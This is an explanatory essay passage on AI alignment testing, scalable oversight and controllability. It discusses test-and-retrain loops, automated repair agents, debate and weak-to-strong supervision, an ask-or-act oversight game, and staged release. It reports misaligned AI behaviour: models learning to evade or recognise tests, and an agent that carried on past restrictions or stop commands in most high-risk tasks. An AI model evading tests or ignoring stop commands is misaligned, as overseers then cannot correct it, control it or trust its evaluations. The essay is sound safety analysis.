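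In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, published in 2025, the researcher Sam Bowman largely gives up on confident arguments for safety. He expects powerful systems to arrive before anyone can reliably predict whether a given attempt at alignment will work. Developers should therefore concentrate on catching failures, as the bumpers in a bowling lane keep a beginner's ball out of the gutter. The plan is a feedback loop:

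1. Train the model to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Test it with many largely independent methods, such as examining its internal representations and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If a test finds signs of misalignment, look for the approximate cause.
4. Rewind the training as far as necessary, change it, and try again.
5. When no test finds anything, release the model gradually and keep monitoring it.

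Bowman hypothesizes that the loop should reach a model that passes every test after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that such a model should very probably be aligned. He says he is not certain of either claim.

A short calculation shows what the second part depends on. Let a be the chance that a round of training produces an aligned model, which always passes, and M the chance that a misaligned model passes every test. If the developer trains until a model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is

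(1 − a) × M / (a + (1 − a) × M)

If six tests each miss half of misaligned models, and do so independently, then M, the chance that a misaligned model passes all six, is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If one misaligned model in ten can evade all six for the same reason, and the tests still miss half of the others independently, M rises to about 11%.

| Chance that one round gives an aligned model | Average rounds, independent tests | Passing model is misaligned, independent tests | Passing model is misaligned, shared blind spot |
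|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 9 | 12% | 51% |
| 1% | 39 | 61% | 92% |

Six mediocre tests work well if alignment is fairly easy and badly if it is hard. A developer who has been through dozens of rounds should therefore suspect the model that finally passes, even if nothing in training taught it to evade the tests. Bowman worries that training does teach this, because each round puts some selection pressure on models to evade the tests. He thinks excellent tests might stay reliable for thousands of rounds, while only two or three tests might become unreliable after a handful. The shared blind spot matters for the same reason as in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

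In 2025 Bowman wrote that there were essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. But after later reviewing security incidents that involved its own models, Anthropic said its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." Better tests might have caught it, and Bowman's plan includes monitoring after release because he expected tests to miss some cases. He argued, though, that half a dozen methods would be enough if they were built to a high standard, and the audits run by Anthropic, one of the leading developers, did not meet that standard.

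Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar cycle. A model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused internal access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the training, and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access.

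The newsletter thezvi welcomed the pause but objected that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb." The objection is strongest when a patch removes the symptom the test detects but leaves the cause. Bowman tries to prevent this by requiring developers to look for the cause before they retrain, though he asks only for an approximate one.

He also limits the plan to systems at about the level of human experts. A model much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get around the tests in ways that no human tester would think of.

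### Automating the repair

The repair half of the feedback loop has become much faster. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) described AI agents that look for ways to train away ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported an agent that reduced several such failures with little human help.

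Chen and colleagues set five agents to work on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent reads earlier research, proposes a training method, trains a small model for about half an hour, sends it to a separate evaluator, and tries again. On each benchmark, the evaluator works out how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

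A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero. This matters because the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised for a single benchmark.

For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and it kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, but the conditions favored the agents. The human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison.

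The main experiments used models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models developers are worried about. In a further experiment, agents reduced all ten failures together on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The larger limitation is that every one of these failures already had a benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose the failures partly for this reason, since an automated researcher is more dangerous where only fallible human judgement can determine whether a repair worked.

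Quick repairs give developers time to try more fixes before the next release, but don't help them find a fault that no benchmark measures. They could even make such faults harder to find, since 150 attempts against the same benchmarks create a lot of selection pressure. The hidden benchmark is meant to catch methods that do well only on the visible ones, and it protects the result only as long as developers don't repeatedly use it to choose between methods.

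### AI systems that check other AI systems

When people can't keep up with an agent or can't judge its work, another AI system can help them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connects this problem, known as scalable oversight, with the problem of aligning models smarter than people. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges which case is better. In another, a person breaks a hard question into parts small enough to check. A developer can also use a trusted weaker model to supervise an untrusted stronger one, and then use the stronger model, once checked, to supervise the next.

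These methods make it possible to measure an agent's behaviour in time to correct it, because an AI reviewer can read everything an agent writes as fast as the agent writes it. They still depend on the reviewer being honest and able to recognise faults in the work of a more capable system. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which weaker language models judged stronger ones. Oversight worked in some settings but failed when the gap in ability became too large.

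In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues used results from models of different strengths to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system stronger than the overseer. They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should score about 91%. They estimated that oversight of a system 400 points stronger would succeed about 52% of the time in debate, but only 9 to 14% of the time in a game of social deception, a search for backdoors hidden in code, and a war game. The rates fell further as the gap widened.

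Splitting a large gap into several smaller ones can help. Suppose the task favours the overseer by 400 points, as checking a proof is easier than finding one. In each step, the overseer then succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((gap − 400)/400))

and the whole chain works only if every step does.

| Steps in the chain | Total gap of 400 points | Total gap of 800 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
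| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 10 | 31% | 23% |

With too few steps, each overseer is much weaker than the system it oversees, but each added step is another chance for oversight to fail. Even with the best number of steps, oversight fails about two-thirds of the time across the larger gap. If the task gave the overseer no advantage, a single step across 400 points would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%. The calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that choosing tasks that are easy to check matters more than adding overseers.

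The methods may improve. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This is progress on one version of the problem, in which people can score the results. They would not have that check when supervising a model that knows more than anyone able to grade it.

### An agent that asks first

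Overseers could focus their attention if the agent told them when it needed help. Overman and Bayati model this as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, an existing AI model proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the person oversees, the person can replace the proposed action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the action goes ahead. The person can't overrule an agent that has decided to act, because Overman and Bayati wanted to model systems where forcing an intervention is impossible or impractical.

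Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the person does not lose. This holds if both sides' incentives follow a single shared function and the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both the same score. The result is then nearly automatic, because anything that raises the agent's score also raises the person's. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as requirements for the designer to build in.

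Their shared score subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action and small amounts for asking and overseeing. In one experiment, the penalty was 50 and the smaller amounts were 0.1 each. If a proposed action had a 2% chance of being unsafe, the expected penalty would be 1.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Agent asks | −1.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the person to oversee. But asking only makes the outcome worse if the person never oversees, and overseeing only makes it worse if the agent never asks. Both sides can therefore settle into the top-left cell, where the agent doesn't ask, the person doesn't oversee, and neither can do better by changing alone. In this example, the agent does better by asking only if the person oversees more than 10% of the time. If the supervisor is bored, as the operator in Tempe was,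 the agent could learn to stop asking.

Overman and Bayati prove that whenever a safe arrangement exists, there is one that needs the least oversight and that neither side can improve alone without making it unsafe. The theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will find this arrangement, but it did in their experiments. In one small grid world, the experimenters put lava on an agent's usual route after training it. The overseer could only pick a random move that avoided the lava, yet violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the two sides intervened on about 28% of steps.

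The more realistic test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant follows vague instructions for tasks such as operating smart locks and making trades. After training on 114 of them, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones in the other 30. The simulated human was also a language model, trained for the purpose and not subject to fatigue. The experimenters had also decided in advance which steps were risky, and built the scenarios so that asking and overseeing together always prevented the harm.

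An agent that asks before it acts waits for the correction, so the correction does not come too late. But the agent has to recognise the danger first, and the designer has to define the unsafe actions that the penalty covers, so the designer still faces the specification problem.

### Stopping an agent that does not ask

Some agents will carry on without asking, so people also need to be able to stop them. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, call this controllability and distinguish it from alignment, which concerns how a system usually behaves. They want a controllable system to have five properties:

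- Authority: instructions from people with more authority override the task.
- Interruptibility: a stop command halts the work in time, including any other route to the same goal.
- Runtime enforceability: the system blocks forbidden actions instead of merely discouraging them in training.
- Persistence: the agent can't forget or get round a restriction later in the task.
- Auditability: logs show what each control did.

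An agent built on GPT-5.2, an older model than Sol or Astra, carried on despite a restriction or stop condition in 63% of 900 high-risk tasks. Adding publicly available safety instructions lowered this rate to 58%, and automatically selecting the agent's skills lowered it to 59%. In tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the failure rate stayed at 90% or more. The agent often acknowledged a restriction, added a cautious remark, and went on with the useful parts of the forbidden task.

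The figures aren't a general failure rate, because Li and colleagues built the tasks with methods meant to trick models and then kept those with a clear conflict. The tasks also put the restriction in text that the agent could read and ignore. An operator who withdraws an agent's password or cuts its network connection doesn't need its cooperation. The experiment is good evidence that telling an agent to stop is a weak form of authority, but it provides little evidence about external switches.

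Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and propose a separate layer that checks every action before it takes effect, keeps track of which restrictions apply, and can end the run. This layer, which resembles a Simplex guard for software agents, would restore authority over the agent. They describe it as a design target and have not built it. Someone would still have to state the restrictions precisely enough for the layer to enforce them, and know when to end the run.

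### Buying time for correction

Developers can also change the conditions around the agent so that people have longer to correct it. Staged release does this by limiting how much harm a fault can cause before anyone understands it. For example, a fault might cause harm in one run out of 10,000, and the developer might need five reports to recognise the pattern and another three days to fix it.

| Runs per day | Time until five reports | People harmed before the fix |
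|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 days | 5 |
| 10,000 | 5 days | 8 |
| 100,000 | 12 hours | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 hours | 305 |

Starting with 10,000 runs a day prevents nearly all the harm of a full release and reveals the fault in five days. An even smaller start would save three more people but take ten times as long. The method depends on people noticing and reporting the harm, and on no single run doing irreparable damage. It also misses faults that appear only when many agents work together.

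A pause goes further by stopping the process. OpenAI used its pause in July to build new tests, and in August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek. A pause in training doesn't stop copies already in use, and it puts the company at a disadvantage because competitors keep training. Bowman acknowledges that his plan depends on competition and regulation leaving developers enough time. A pause also accomplishes little unless the developer learns something from it, so a company needs to decide beforehand what evidence would justify restarting.

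Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company, with access to its models and records before release. They could improve the measurement and shorten the delay before outsiders learn of a problem. In the Medicare case, 83 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian agency. An outside review such as Redwood's starts after the company has finished its own analysis and chosen to share it. Manheim and Homewood point out that companies have reasons to hide failures, or at least not to search hard for them, so an assessor who doesn't have to wait for an invitation is valuable.

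How much an evaluator can achieve depends on the terms of the job. An evaluator who can only write a report provides oversight, while the power to hold back a release gives some control. In both cases, the evaluator must understand the model well enough to find what the company's staff missed, and must have access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

Companies can withdraw voluntary arrangements when they become inconvenient. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called in September for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Such rules could give every developer the same time to correct its systems, which would reduce the disadvantage to any one developer of pausing. Regulators would need their own way of measuring a model's capabilities, and if the model can recognise tests, the results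 could mislead regulators as easily as they mislead its developers.
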